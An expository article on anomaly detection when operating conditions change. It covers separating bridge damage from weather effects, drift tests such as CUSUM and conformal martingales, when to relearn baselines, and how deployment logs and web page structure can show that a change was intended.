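*Disentangling Damage from Operational Variability* (Jian, Stoura and colleagues, 2026) notes that measuring every relevant condition is rarely feasible on a real structure. Several signals from the same structure can partly make up for the missing measurements, because the same weather affects all of them.

Suppose the simplified bridge has a second natural frequency of 10.00 Hz at freezing point, which falls by 0.03 Hz per degree. On a graph of one frequency against the other, healthy readings lie along a line, since each degree of warming lowers the second frequency three times as much as the first. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the data varies most, then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already found. Here the first direction runs along the line. The analyst assumes that the weather causes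 the variation in this direction, discards that variation, and monitors how far new readings lie from the line.

With many sensors, the analyst does not know how many directions to discard. Neumann, Mendler and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Reconstruction and Monitoring of Load Test Data under Varying Environmental Conditions*, warn that discarding too few leaves some of the weather's effects in the data, while discarding too many can remove signs of damage. The usual method also needs data from the undamaged structure in a wide range of weather. *Separating damage from environmental effects affecting civil structures* reduces that requirement by building the baseline from two opposite extremes of weather and adding new measurements one at a time. Its tests included data from the Z24 bridge.

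Cointegration, which Cross adapted from econometrics, looks for a combination of signals whose shared trend cancels out. A series is stationary if its statistical properties, such as its mean and spread, do not change over time. Two or more nonstationary series are cointegrated if some weighted sum of them is stationary. For the simplified bridge, with T as the temperature in degrees, the right weights are 3 and −1:

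3f₁ − f₂ = 3(4.00 − 0.01T) − (10.00 − 0.03T) = 2.00

Three times the first frequency minus the second does not depend on temperature. The frequencies are 4.00 and 10.00 Hz at 0 °C and 3.70 and 9.10 Hz at 30 °C, and this combination is 2.00 Hz both times. If damage lowers only the first frequency, by 0.10 Hz, the combination falls to 1.70 Hz at any temperature.

In practice the analyst finds the weights in two steps:

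1. Check that all the signals are nonstationary to the same degree. A series is integrated of order one if it is nonstationary but its changes from one reading to the next are stationary. The augmented Dickey–Fuller test examines this.
2. Estimate the weights that make the combination as stationary as possible, usually with the Johansen procedure, a maximum-likelihood method. A set of n signals can have up to n − 1 independent combinations of this kind.

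Cross tested the idea on a simulated chain of ten masses joined by springs, whose stiffness depended on a steadily falling temperature. A weighted sum of the first two natural frequencies stayed level while the frequencies drifted. When Cross halved the stiffness of the second spring partway through a new run, the sum soon moved outside its three-sigma limits.

For the simplified bridge, both methods monitor the same combination. They can differ on real data, because principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the data varies, while cointegration looks for a combination without a trend. In their basic forms, both rely on straight-line relationships, which frost can break. If frozen asphalt raised both frequencies by 0.05 Hz for every degree below zero, they would be 4.20 and 10.20 Hz at −4 °C, and the combination would rise to 2.40 even though the bridge was healthy. Cross used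 the Z24 to motivate a nonlinear version of cointegration.

To handle the Z24's curved relationships, Dervilis and colleagues condensed its four frequencies into two numbers, using a method that keeps neighbouring observations close together. They trained a regression model to predict one number from the other on the first 500 observations, none of them from weather below −5 °C. The model predicted most of the later healthy readings correctly, including much of the deep-frost data, and its errors exceeded the threshold once the damage began. The test was easier than live monitoring would be, because the condensing step used the whole data set, including the frost and the damage.

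Jian and colleagues use an autoencoder with two codes. Training pushes the first code to stay the same throughout a baseline period in which the weather and traffic vary, while the second can absorb those variations. The detector scores new data on the first code only. The structure can already be damaged during the baseline period, as long as the damage does not change. The method would suit a bridge like KW51, whose baseline period probably included defective connections, but the detector could then report only further damage.

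### Separate baselines for separate regimes

Some systems switch between a few distinct ways of operating. If the web service handles about 100 requests a minute by day and 40 at night, with standard deviations of 10 and 5, the operator can keep two baselines and use one by day and the other at night. A reading of 80 at three in the morning is then eight standard deviations above normal, while the same reading at noon is two below. An engineer could likewise fit one line to a bridge's readings taken above freezing and another to those taken below.

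Splitting the data by operating condition leaves less data for each baseline. To set a threshold with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, Burger's procedure requires at least 999 normal observations beyond those used to train the model. With hourly readings, a separate baseline for frost would require about 42 days of freezing weather for the threshold alone, which can take several winters to collect in a mild climate.

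When nobody records the operating regime, software can try to infer it from the data. STAD, a state-transition model for data streams, assigns periods with different distributions to different states and keeps an autoencoder for each state. When an earlier distribution returns, STAD can reuse that state's autoencoder, which suits recurring shifts such as a shop's December traffic. STAD can detect that a service has entered a new state, but it can't determine whether that state is acceptable.

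### When conditions change the spread as well as the average

Subtracting a predicted average does not correct for weather-related changes in the variation around that average. Neumann, Wittenberg and Gertheiss (2026), in *Higher-Order Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring*, found that the correlations between KW51's natural frequencies were highest in cold, humid weather and lowest in warm, dry weather. The variances were also much larger in the cold.

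If residuals vary more in the cold, a single threshold for all weather is too strict in the cold and too lax the rest of the time. Suppose that a bridge's frequency residuals have a standard deviation of 0.01 Hz in mild weather and 0.03 Hz in frost, and that a tenth of the readings are taken in frost. The overall standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.03²), or about 0.013 Hz, which puts three-sigma limits at about ±0.040 Hz. In frost, about 18% of healthy readings fall outside these limits. In mild weather, damage that lowers the frequency by 0.03 Hz triggers an alarm in only about 15% of readings, compared with 50% if the limits were based on mild weather alone.

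The remedy is to let the covariance matrix depend on the conditions. One way to estimate it is as follows:

1. For each training observation xᵢ, compute the residual rᵢ = xᵢ − m(zᵢ).
2. To find what is normal under conditions z, give each training observation a weight according to how similar its conditions were: wᵢ(z) = exp(−‖zᵢ − z‖² / 2h²).
3. Take the weighted average of the products of the residuals.

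This gives the conditional covariance matrix:

Σ(z) = [w₁(z) r₁r₁ᵀ + … + wₙ(z) rₙrₙᵀ] / [w₁(z) + … + wₙ(z)]

The bandwidth h sets how quickly the weights fall off. With h = 2 °C, an observation at exactly the current temperature has a weight of 1, one that is 2 degrees away has 0.61, and one that is 6 degrees away has 0.01. The conditional Mahalanobis distance then replaces the fixed mean and covariance of the ordinary version with these estimates:

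D²(x, z) = (x − m(z))ᵀ Σ(z)⁻¹ (x − m(z))

A residual of 0.03 Hz would thus count as three standard deviations in mild weather and one in frost.

Wittenberg and colleagues tested a related method on one KW51 frequency, using data recorded after the strengthening. A baseline that adjusted only the average gave 17 alarms in the reference period, 14 of them on days at or below 2 °C. A baseline whose covariance also varied with temperature gave one alarm. In May 2021 workers replaced some of the bridge's rails, a legitimate change that served as a small test signal. The first baseline missed it, while the second gave an alarm on the last day of the work and on the next two days.

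Both baselines were fitted to data from the reference period, and each had five alarms that were probably false in the following 18 months. However, Wittenberg and colleagues used different procedures to set the two thresholds, so the covariance may not account for the whole difference in that comparison.

### The load tests on the Vahrendorfer Stadtweg bridge

Researchers simulated damage to the Vahrendorfer Stadtweg bridge, which carries farm traffic over a motorway south of Hamburg, by placing bags of sand at the middle of its 50-metre length. From 22 February to 23 March 2024, the load was 680 kg, then 1,420 kg and finally 2,160 kg, for about ten days each. Six sensors recorded strain, the slight stretching and compression of the concrete.

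Neumann and colleagues compared three ways of removing the effect of temperature from hourly averages of these readings. The first discarded the leading principal component, the second subtracted the average expected at the current temperature, and the third also adjusted the covariance. The results of each went into a control chart that tracks a running average. κ is the fraction of that average that comes from the newest reading, so a low κ makes older readings count for more and the chart better at detecting small, lasting changes. The table gives the number of false alarms and, after the slash, the share of readings taken with the weights in place that set off an alarm.

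| κ | Component discarded | Average subtracted | Covariance adjusted too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 / 0% | 9 / 0% | 12 / 100% |
| 0.2 | 9 / 0% | 11 / 0% | 6 / 87% |
| 0.3 | 12 / 0% | 15 / 0% | 6 / 76% |
| 1.0 | 85 / 0% | 92 / 0% | 21 / 64% |

Only the method that adjusted the covariance detected the weights, and it did so at every setting. It also had the fewest false alarms except at κ = 0.1, where it had the most.

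The result is strong evidence that the covariance mattered on this bridge, but it is less informative about false alarms in everyday use. Training data ran until 17 February, only a few days before the first weight was added, and the two main clusters of false alarms, in October and December, fell within the training period. *Data Set of Load Tests and Structural Health Monitoring of a Concrete Box Girder Bridge* (2024) cautions that temperature and loading stage were not independent in these tests, so differences in detection rates between stages may partly reflect the weather.

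*Removal of Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring through Conditional Covariances* is a second analysis of the same bridge. Its training data ended on 1 February, which left about three weeks of healthy readings for checking false alarms. The conditions were two temperatures and humidity, and readings were taken every ten minutes. An additive model, which sums a separate effect for each condition, gave 13 false alarms. A more flexible model, which let the effect of one condition depend on another, gave 65 and also detected fewer of the readings with added weights. Three weeks contain about 3,000 ten-minute readings, so even the better model's false alarm rate was roughly 0.4%, four times the intended 0.1%.

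### Damage that looks like a change in the weather

Any method that removes the effect of the weather can also hide damage that has the same effect. On the simplified bridge, damage might lower the first frequency by 0.05 Hz and the second by 0.15 Hz. The combination 3f₁ − f₂ stays at 2.00 because the two changes have the same ratio as those caused by warming. Neither principal component analysis nor cointegration can then distinguish the damaged bridge from a healthy one that is 5 degrees warmer. Something like this may have happened at the Z24 bridge, where Dervilis and colleagues found that some of the early damage data overlapped with data from hot weather.

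In this example, a thermometer shows that the bridge is not 5 degrees warmer, so the regression leaves residuals of −0.05 and −0.15 Hz. Measuring the conditions is therefore worth the expense even when having several signals seems to make it unnecessary.

Measured conditions help only if the fault cannot change them. If a web service's baseline predicts requests from processor load, a retry loop raises both, so the prediction rises with the load and the residual stays small. The hour of the day is a safer input because no fault in the service can alter it. Similarly, Cross's model of the Tamar Bridge used the deck's vibration as an input, so damage that made the deck vibrate more could have changed the prediction as well as the measured movement.

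Damage can also coincide with a change in conditions by chance. If a crack grows from July to January during the training period, the regression may attribute the crack's effect to the falling temperature and predict the same effect every winter. A second year of training data would help, because the frequencies would not return to their earlier values the following July.

### Conditions outside the training range

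The accuracy of a conditional baseline under given conditions depends on how well its training data cover them. Cross used the first half of the data to train the Tamar model and the last two months, which were colder than anything in the training period, to test it. The predictions got worse as the temperature fell, and a fixed threshold on their errors produced many false alarms.

The model was a Gaussian process, a type of regression that gives a confidence interval with each prediction and widens it where training data is scarce. Using that interval as the threshold prevented many false alarms, but the detector becomes less sensitive as the interval widens. If the standard deviation of the prediction on the simplified bridge grows from 0.02 to 0.06 Hz, the three-sigma limit moves from 0.06 to 0.18 Hz, and the damage that caused a residual of −0.15 Hz no longer triggers an alarm. When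 the interval is wide, the lack of an alarm is therefore inconclusive, and the operator may want to send an inspector if the condition lasts.

Combinations of conditions are harder to handle than single values. Humidity of 90% and a temperature of 20 °C may each be common in the training data but rarely occur together. This probably explains the flexible model's 65 false alarms in Hamburg, where the weeks after training brought combinations of temperature and humidity that the training data barely covered. The additive model could still make a reasonable prediction from the separate effects, but it would be wrong wherever the conditions interact.

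The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of conditions. Dividing each of three conditions into ten bands gives 1,000 combinations. Seven months of ten-minute readings would supply about 31 observations per combination if they were evenly spread, but weather never spreads them evenly, so some combinations would have fewer. With six sensors, each combination's covariance matrix has 21 separate entries to estimate from those observations. In simulations by Neumann and colleagues, the weighting method described above became less accurate as they added conditions that had no effect. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was less accurate at first but hardly got worse.

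The detector also needs measurements of the operating conditions for as long as it runs. On the Vahrendorfer Stadtweg bridge, gaps in the temperature record made some adjusted readings unreliable or impossible to compute.

For some legitimate changes, no earlier data exists. The KW51 bridge's connections had not been strengthened before 2019, so earlier records could not show how the strengthened bridge would respond to cold. Adding "strengthened" to the list of conditions would have marked the detector's old predictions as no longer applicable, but the engineers still needed new data to replace them.

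## Detecting that a baseline is out of date

The engineers on the KW51 bridge knew when the old baseline stopped applying because they knew when the strengthening work began. An operator who gets no such notice has to detect the change from the data, and ordinary alarms are a poor guide because each one concerns a single observation. Suppose that the web service's normal traffic rises from 100 to 110 requests a minute, still with a standard deviation of 10. The chance that a normal reading exceeds the threshold of 130 rises from 0.135% to 2.3%, so the first alarm comes after about 44 minutes on average. It looks the same as the two false alarms the operator was already getting every day.

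A drift test checks whether many readings, taken together, still follow the distribution that the baseline describes. It can detect a shift even if no single reading is unusual, but it cannot show whether the change was legitimate.

### Cumulative sums

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of how far readings exceed their normal mean μ. It subtracts a fixed allowance k from each deviation and never lets the total fall below zero:

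C₀ = 0,  Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + (xₙ − μ) − k)

The alarm sounds when the total exceeds a decision limit h. Bourazas (2026), in a set of university lecture slides titled *Statistical Process Control*, explains that a plain sum of deviations would not work because it drifts further from zero by chance, even when nothing has changed. The allowance makes the total fall on average while readings are normal, and the reset at zero keeps earlier normal readings from delaying an alarm. The best allowance is half the size of the shift that the operator wants to detect.

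For a rise of 10 requests, the allowance is therefore 5, and a common decision limit is five standard deviations, or 50. Suppose the first readings after the rise are 112, 104, 121, 108, 115, 109 and 118. The total after each reading is 7, 6, 22, 25, 35, 39 and 52, so the alarm goes off at the seventh reading, although no reading came near 130. On average, each reading after the rise adds 110 − 100 − 5 = 5 to the total, so reaching 50 should take about ten readings.

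Bourazas gives an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund that confirms this. With a for the allowance minus the shift, and b for the decision limit plus 1.166, both in standard deviations, the average number of readings until an alarm is

(e^(2ab) − 2ab − 1) / (2a²)

Before the rise, a = 0.5 and b = 6.166, which gives about 938 readings between false alarms. After it, a = −0.5, which gives 10.3 readings until detection.

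| | Average wait for a false alarm | Average wait to detect a rise to 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Single readings above 130 | 741 minutes | 44 minutes |
| CUSUM, allowance 5, limit 50 | about 938 minutes | about 10 minutes |

The CUSUM is thus four times as fast here and also raises fewer false alarms. *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance of a control chart*, a blog post from the statistics software maker JMP, tabulates how this advantage depends on the size of the shift. Among charts that detect both rises and falls, a CUSUM takes 38 readings to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, while a three-sigma limit on single readings takes 155. For a shift of three standard deviations, the single-reading limit is slightly faster, at 2 readings against 2.6, and many operators run both.

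Detecting a fall in traffic requires a second total that adds up deviations in the other direction. Running both totals at these settings halves the average wait for a false alarm to about 469 minutes. When one of the totals raises an alarm, the time of the first reading after that total was last zero is an estimate of when the shift began, which helps the operator decide which data to relearn the baseline from.

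The CUSUM guarantees a certain average wait before a false alarm. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that, among all tests with the same average wait, a CUSUM has the shortest detection delay for the shift it is tuned to. Both the guarantee and the proof require independent readings whose distribution under normal conditions is known. Bourazas gives the example of a chart designed for one false alarm in 200 readings. If half of each reading's deviation carries over to the next, as may happen when busy minutes come in runs, the chart raises a false alarm every 38 readings. The usual remedy is to apply the CUSUM to forecast errors, which are closer to independent. The residuals of a conditional baseline can be used the same way, so that the CUSUM's total does not climb whenever the weather changes.

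### Comparing an old window with a recent one

A CUSUM for the mean can miss a change that leaves the mean where it was, such as traffic becoming steadier. Window tests are more general. The detector keeps a reference window of readings from the baseline period, slides a second window along the newest readings, and measures how much the two distributions differ. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

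D = max over x of |F_old(x) − F_recent(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of readings in a window that are at or below x. The detector then calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large.

*Unsupervised Incremental Learning with Dual Concept Drift Detection for Identifying Anomalous Sequences* (Li, Malialis and colleagues, 2024) uses windows of 200 observations on real data and raises an alarm if that probability is below 0.001. With these settings, D has to exceed about 0.19. Two normal distributions one standard deviation apart have a D of 0.38, so when traffic rises from 100 to 110, roughly half of the recent window has to be readings taken after the rise before the alarm goes off. That takes about 100 minutes, compared with 10 for the CUSUM, which has the advantage of looking for one particular kind of change.

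The false-alarm guarantee covers a single comparison. If all the readings are independent and nothing has changed, each comparison has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. One comparison every 200 minutes would produce a false alarm about every 139 days on average. Comparing every minute would produce about 1.4 a day on average. These would mostly come in clusters, because successive windows share nearly all their readings. Running a separate test on each of ten measurements raises the chance of at least one false alarm to as much as 1% per round of comparisons.

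A short window reacts quickly but misses small shifts that a long one would detect more slowly. Adaptive windows do not need a length chosen in advance. ADWIN, a widely used adaptive-window algorithm, adds each new reading to its window, then checks whether the window can be split into an older and a newer part whose averages differ by more than chance would explain. If it can, ADWIN drops old readings. The user sets δ, an upper bound on the chance of wrongly dropping data at any one step when the mean has not changed.

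Detecting gradual change also depends on whether the old window stays fixed or moves forward with the new one. If traffic grows by 10 requests over 100 days, two neighbouring 200-minute windows differ by about 0.014 requests on average, which no test would detect. Comparing new windows with a fixed one from the first day would eventually reveal the growth.

### Betting that something has changed

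A conformal test martingale needs no assumption about the distribution of normal readings. Its value is like the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets at each reading against the hypothesis that nothing has changed.

1. Give the new reading a score sₙ, such as its distance from the nearest training data.
2. Rank it among all the scores so far. The p-value pₙ is the share of scores that are higher, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.
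3. Multiply the capital by a betting function of the p-value: Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ × g(pₙ).

The function g must average 1 over the interval from 0 to 1, so the gambler can expect no profit if nothing has changed. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, then gives the guarantee:

P(the capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

If the test raises an alarm when its capital reaches 100, the probability of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs.

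*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues, 2017) includes a simple bet, the simplest in the paper, that multiplies the capital by 1.5 if the p-value is below 0.5 and by 0.5 otherwise. Suppose the web service uses the request count itself as the score and has a long record of normal readings for comparison. After traffic rises to 110, about 84% of readings lie in the upper half of the old distribution, so their p-values are below 0.5. The capital then typically grows by 26% a minute and goes from 1 to 100 in about 20 minutes.

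That estimate assumes that the rise comes at the very start. While traffic is normal, the gambler tends to lose money, and after 100 minutes the capital is typically below a millionth. Winning it back takes so long that the alarm would come about 80 minutes after the rise. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, therefore recommend Ville's rule only for the early part of a test. Later on they use a CUSUM version, which measures the profit since the most favourable moment to have started betting:

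γₙ = g(pₙ) × max(γₙ₋₁, 1)

Volkhonskiy and colleagues had earlier used the logarithm of nearly the same quantity and accepted that Ville's guarantee no longer applied. Vovk and colleagues replace it with a guarantee that, if the alarm is raised when γ reaches c, the average wait for a false alarm is at least c readings. With c = 1,000, the simple bet would detect the rise in traffic after roughly 30 minutes. The ordinary CUSUM takes about 10 minutes at a similar false alarm rate, but only if the operator has specified the distribution of normal readings correctly.

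Volkhonskiy and colleagues measured this delay in simulations where the mean shifted by one standard deviation after 100 readings, allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm before the shift. A CUSUM given both distributions took 6 readings on average to detect the shift. The simple bet took about 34 with a nearest-neighbour score, and 14 with a score that assumed normal distributions and used an exactly correct guess at the new mean. The choice of bet matters at least as much as the choice of score, since another standard bet took 193 readings with the nearest-neighbour score.

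The score also determines which changes the test can detect. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality ratings of white wines, then switched to red wines and ran the CUSUM version with c = 10,000. The median delay was 68 wines when the score was a random forest's signed prediction error, and 221 when they ignored the sign. It was 29 when the score was only the distance from a wine's chemical measurements to the nearest training example. This distance score suits novelty detection because it needs no ratings or other labels. However, it also reacts to shifts that leave the predictions as accurate as before, for which Vovk and colleagues consider retraining unnecessary.

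In some runs the capital stopped growing after a while. The test ranks each new wine among all the wines seen so far, so red wines gradually stop looking unusual as more of them appear. An operator who ignores the early signs of a shift may therefore find that later readings add no further evidence.

Vovk and colleagues turn these tests into two rules for retraining a prediction model that should last for a million observations. Each rule runs three martingales and raises an alarm when two of them cross their thresholds. Under the variable schedule, the operator retrains when a statistic that resembles γ and adds up the profits from all possible starting points reaches a million. If nothing changes, a model then lasts at least about a million observations on average, but individual lifetimes vary widely. In simulations of a single such statistic, half of them fell outside the range from 320,000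 to 1.56 million. Under the fixed schedule, the operator retrains on a planned date, or earlier if γ reaches 400,000. Both schedules also use Ville's rule with a threshold of 100 to cover the early period. If nothing changes, the fixed schedule has at most a 3% chance of retraining early, which makes it easier to plan around.

### Runs of anomalies and drift

Anomalies can set off a drift test. A single reading of 160 adds 55 to the web service's CUSUM, which is enough on its own to exceed the limit. The operator could cap each reading at 130 before adding it, so that no reading adds more than 25, but a run of anomalies would still set off the test. For example, the retry loop that adds 35 requests a minute would do so within a few minutes.

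The drift test fails to detect large drifts if it runs only on readings that the detector has classified as normal. If normal traffic jumps to 160, nearly every reading exceeds the detector's limit of 130, so the detector classifies it as an anomaly and the drift test receives almost no new data.

Li and colleagues' method, VAE4AS, runs one test on each group. It uses a variational autoencoder, whose encoder produces a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. The method treats an observation as anomalous if its error is more than two standard deviations above the average error in recent training data.

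- For observations classified as normal, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares their codes with those in a reference window. A p-value below 0.01 triggers a warning, and the system starts to collect data for a new model. A p-value below 0.001 triggers the alarm. A warning lapses if no alarm follows within 100 steps.
- For observations classified as anomalous, the system measures how far the latest 50 lie from a stored set of known anomalies. If the distance exceeds a preset limit, it concludes that they are normal observations after a drift.

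When either alarm goes off, the system trains a new autoencoder on the data collected since the warning or on the observations it had been classifying as anomalies.

In an experiment with two drifts, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test alone detected only the first and the distance test alone detected neither. Performance fell to zero after the second drift in both cases. Used together, the two tests detected both drifts. Li and colleagues also compared VAE4AS with four other methods on six data sets, including card fraud and semiconductor manufacturing. They scored each method by the geometric mean of the share of anomalies it caught and the share of normal observations it did not flag. VAE4AS ranked in the top two and scored above 0.7 on every data set.

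These conditions were favourable. Li and colleagues created the drifts artificially, for example by multiplying every feature of normal card payments by 0.1, and kept runs of anomalies out of the data for up to 1,000 steps after a drift. The distance test can also separate drift only from anomalies that resemble the stored ones. A new kind of fault that lasts for 50 observations and looks unlike any of them would count as drift, and VAE4AS would then train its new model on the fault.

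### Relearning on a schedule or after an alarm

An operator could also skip drift tests and relearn the baseline every week. In *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?*, Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on 67 hourly records of traffic to Yahoo services, each covering one to two months, and 17 records of Amazon cloud servers, taken every five minutes for 5 to 17 days. They trained the detectors on the first half of each record and divided the second half into weeks for Yahoo and days for the servers. Detectors got credit only for flagging an anomaly at the exact moment it occurred.

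The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of anomalies caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Most of the five detectors did poorly before any relearning. Two that looked for departures from a fitted curve or from neighbouring points scored 0.09 or less, and the researchers dropped them. Spectral residuals, which looks for unusual features in a record's frequencies, scored 0.25 on Yahoo and 0.05 on the servers. SR-CNN, which adds a neural network to spectral residuals, did best at first, with 0.57 and 0.82, but fell to 0.14 and 0.05 when run on one week or day at a time. The LSTM autoencoder, which is built for sequences, scored 0.37 and 0.31 however the researchers divided the data.

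The detectors were then retrained after every period, using either the full history or a recent window of fixed length. The LSTM autoencoder improved with both and did best with the recent window, probably because old data no longer resembled current behaviour. The spectral method's score fell from 0.25 to 0.19 on Yahoo with the recent window and did not change significantly with the full history. SR-CNN never scored above 0.14. A recent window is therefore not always better, since a method that analyses frequencies may need a long record.

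For drift-triggered relearning, the study used a monitor called FEDD. It summarises each window by eight features, such as its variance and how strongly successive readings depend on one another, and tracks a running average of how far these lie from the features of a reference window. FEDD found drift in more than half of the records in the first period alone. The researchers tested it only with the LSTM autoencoder:

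| Relearning | Yahoo: F1 | Precision | Recall | Servers: F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Full history, scheduled | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Full history, triggered | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Recent window, scheduled | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Recent window, triggered | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

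Triggered relearning was always better than no relearning. With a recent window, it was a good substitute for scheduled relearning on the server data, where it achieved most of the gain in F1, but on Yahoo it achieved only 0.04 of the 0.09 gain. Precision with a recent window was about the same under both approaches, so FEDD was a reasonable trigger for an operator who mainly wanted fewer false alarms. Scheduled relearning always had higher recall, and Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest that FEDD missed some of the drifts that mattered.

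The records allowed at most five weekly or nine daily updates, and the researchers did not compare computing time, so the study gives little idea of how much work a trigger saves. The researchers also assumed that anomalies in the training data were already labelled, and they trained the LSTM autoencoder on data without them. An operator who relearns every week from unlabelled data would also train the model on any faults that occurred that week.

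## Evidence that a change was intended

When the KW51 bridge's natural frequencies shifted in May 2019, the cause could be found in the work schedule but not in the sensor data. Besides such records of planned changes, an operator can consult specifications of allowed behaviour, comparable systems that did not change, and people who know the system.

Evidence that a change was intended helps only if a fault would be unlikely to produce it. For example, a signed contract is better evidence of a new customer than the traffic itself, which a retry loop can also generate.

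### Records of planned changes

A bridge operator has work schedules, a software company has deployment logs, and the operator of an AI agent can record when its model or tools change. If a shift begins just after a recorded change, it is reasonable to suspect that the change caused it. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes an update to the software behind a parking service. Processor use had stayed between 22% and 52%, but after the update it swung between zero and nearly 100%. All three of the system's drift detectors responded within about ten minutes. The deployment log explains the timing of the shift, but the swings could still have been unintended.

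Records can also be incomplete. An operator can look up which programs a package manager installed, but *Praxium* (2026) points out that this misses software installed another way. Deployment logs also don't cover events outside the software. *From Load Tests to Live Streams* (2026) describes a detector that flagged a shift in one service's traffic, and the service's contact person traced it to a code deployment. The detector also flagged a surge in a service that redirected users to a homepage after a live event. That surge was legitimate, but the operator would have needed an events calendar to explain it.

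When a company changes its software constantly, almost any fault will have a recorded change shortly before it, even if the two are unrelated. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports more than 300 deployments a day in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with several a day on about 45% of its clusters of machines. If a cluster gets an average of two deployments a day at random times, the chance that at least one falls in the hour before an unrelated fault is 1 − e^(−2/24), or about 8%. For the day before the fault, the chance is 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%.

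Suppose every legitimate shift on this cluster begins within an hour after a deployment. If deployments never caused faults, a deployment in the preceding hour would multiply the odds that a shift is legitimate by 1 / 0.08, or about 12. But if deployments in the preceding hour cause half of all faults, about 54% of faults begin within an hour after a deployment, and a recent deployment less than doubles the odds.

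Gandalf, the system that the paper describes, looks for deployments that cause faults so that engineers can stop them. For each updated component and type of fault, it counts the faults that came after the update on the same machine (P) and those that came before it (B). If P is larger than B, the score for one time window is

log((P − B + 1) / (B + 1))

Gandalf gives an update a score of log 13 if there were 40 faults after it and 2 before, but −log 13 if there were 38 before, because something else was probably already causing the faults. During an operating-system update on more than 200 clusters, for example, defective firmware caused faults both before and after the update. Gandalf adds up the scores for several time windows, giving the most weight to the first hour, and also checks what share of the affected machines had received the update.

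Over eight months, 92.4% of Gandalf's warnings about updates to the machines that run customers' programs were correct. Some of the wrong ones involved delayed harm. For example, one faulty update deleted an important folder without any immediate effect. When a customer's later update used the folder and triggered faults, Gandalf attributed the faults to the later update.

### A web application's pages as a specification

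With a specification of what a system may do, a detector can check new behaviour without waiting for examples, but few systems have a complete, current specification. Maggi, Robertson and colleagues (2009), in *Protecting a Moving Target*, realised that web applications supply part of one automatically, because the links and forms on a page show which requests the application can accept next.

The webanomaly detector looks for attacks in the requests that visitors send to a web application. A request names a page and usually some parameters, such as an account number or a search term. For each parameter, the detector learns features such as the typical length of its values and the characters in them. It also learns the usual order in which visitors open pages. A new version of the application can therefore cause false alarms by adding pages, adding parameters or accepting new values.

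To find out how often websites change, the researchers visited 2,264 public sites every hour from 29 January to 13 April 2009 and collected about 3.3 million pages. The number of forms changed on 922 sites (40.7%), and the number of input fields changed on 660 (29.2%). They checked only one page per site, usually the home page, so they may have missed many changes on other pages. They also followed three large services for several months and found major changes at Yahoo! Mail and YouTube but none at MySpace.

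The detector uses the application's pages as follows:

1. When the application sends a page to a visitor, the detector reads the links and forms on it and extracts the pages they lead to, the names of their parameters and any values that the page lists.
2. If a link or form leads to an unknown page, the detector creates a model for that page and adds the new step to its model of normal visits. If it contains an unknown parameter, the detector creates a profile for the parameter.
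3. If the page lists every permitted value, as a drop-down menu does, the detector adds those values to the profile. Otherwise it learns the profile from the requests that follow.
4. The detector then checks the visitor's next request against the updated models.

For instance, if a bank adds a feedback form with a menu of three subjects, the detector accepts those three from the first day and can still flag a request with any other subject.

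Maggi and colleagues tested the method on 58.7 million recorded requests to 823 web applications, after filtering out known attacks. They added 1,000 attacks to the test data and made artificial changes to the applications' behaviour. Without the method, every new page sequence or parameter set off an alarm. The next table shows the results with the method, at a setting that caught 97.3% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 0.14%.

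| Type of change | Anomalies it caused | False alarms that remained | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sequences of pages | 6,749 | 0 | 100% |
| New parameters | 6,750 | 0 | 100% |
| Altered parameter values | 5,785 | 4,821 | 16.6% |
| Total | 19,284 | 4,821 | 75.0% |

The method did badly on altered values because these changes often aren't visible on the page. If a forum starts to accept the word "now" in a date field that used to take only numbers, its form can look the same as before. The overall reduction of 75% depends on the mix of changes, and it would be much smaller for an upgrade that mostly altered values.

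The two perfect results are also partly due to the design of the test. Whenever the researchers added a page or parameter to the requests, they edited the application's pages to include it, so the evidence was always present. On a real site, scripts in the visitor's browser may create links that the detector does not read, a limitation Maggi and colleagues acknowledge.

The method also assumes that nobody has compromised the application. An attacker who controls it can add a malicious link, and the detector will learn the attack as normal. Maggi and colleagues reply that the attacker would first have to break in, and that the detector would flag the requests involved. Their argument covers only attackers who are limited to sending requests, not someone with a stolen administrator's password. It also relies on a detector that missed 2.7% of the test attacks. On a forum where users can post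 links, a visitor might post a malicious one without breaking in.

Even on a secure site, a link shows only that the application offers a page. A developer may have left a link to a test page by mistake, and the detector would accept requests for that page.

### Comparing changed servers with unchanged ones

Records are most useful in combination with a comparison group. If a release goes to only some of a company's servers, the others show what would probably have happened without it. Difference-in-differences, which freeCodeCamp's *Why A/B Testing Breaks in AI Rollouts and How to Fix It* explains for software releases, subtracts the change in the unchanged group from the change in the updated group:

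effect = (updated after − updated before) − (unchanged after − unchanged before)

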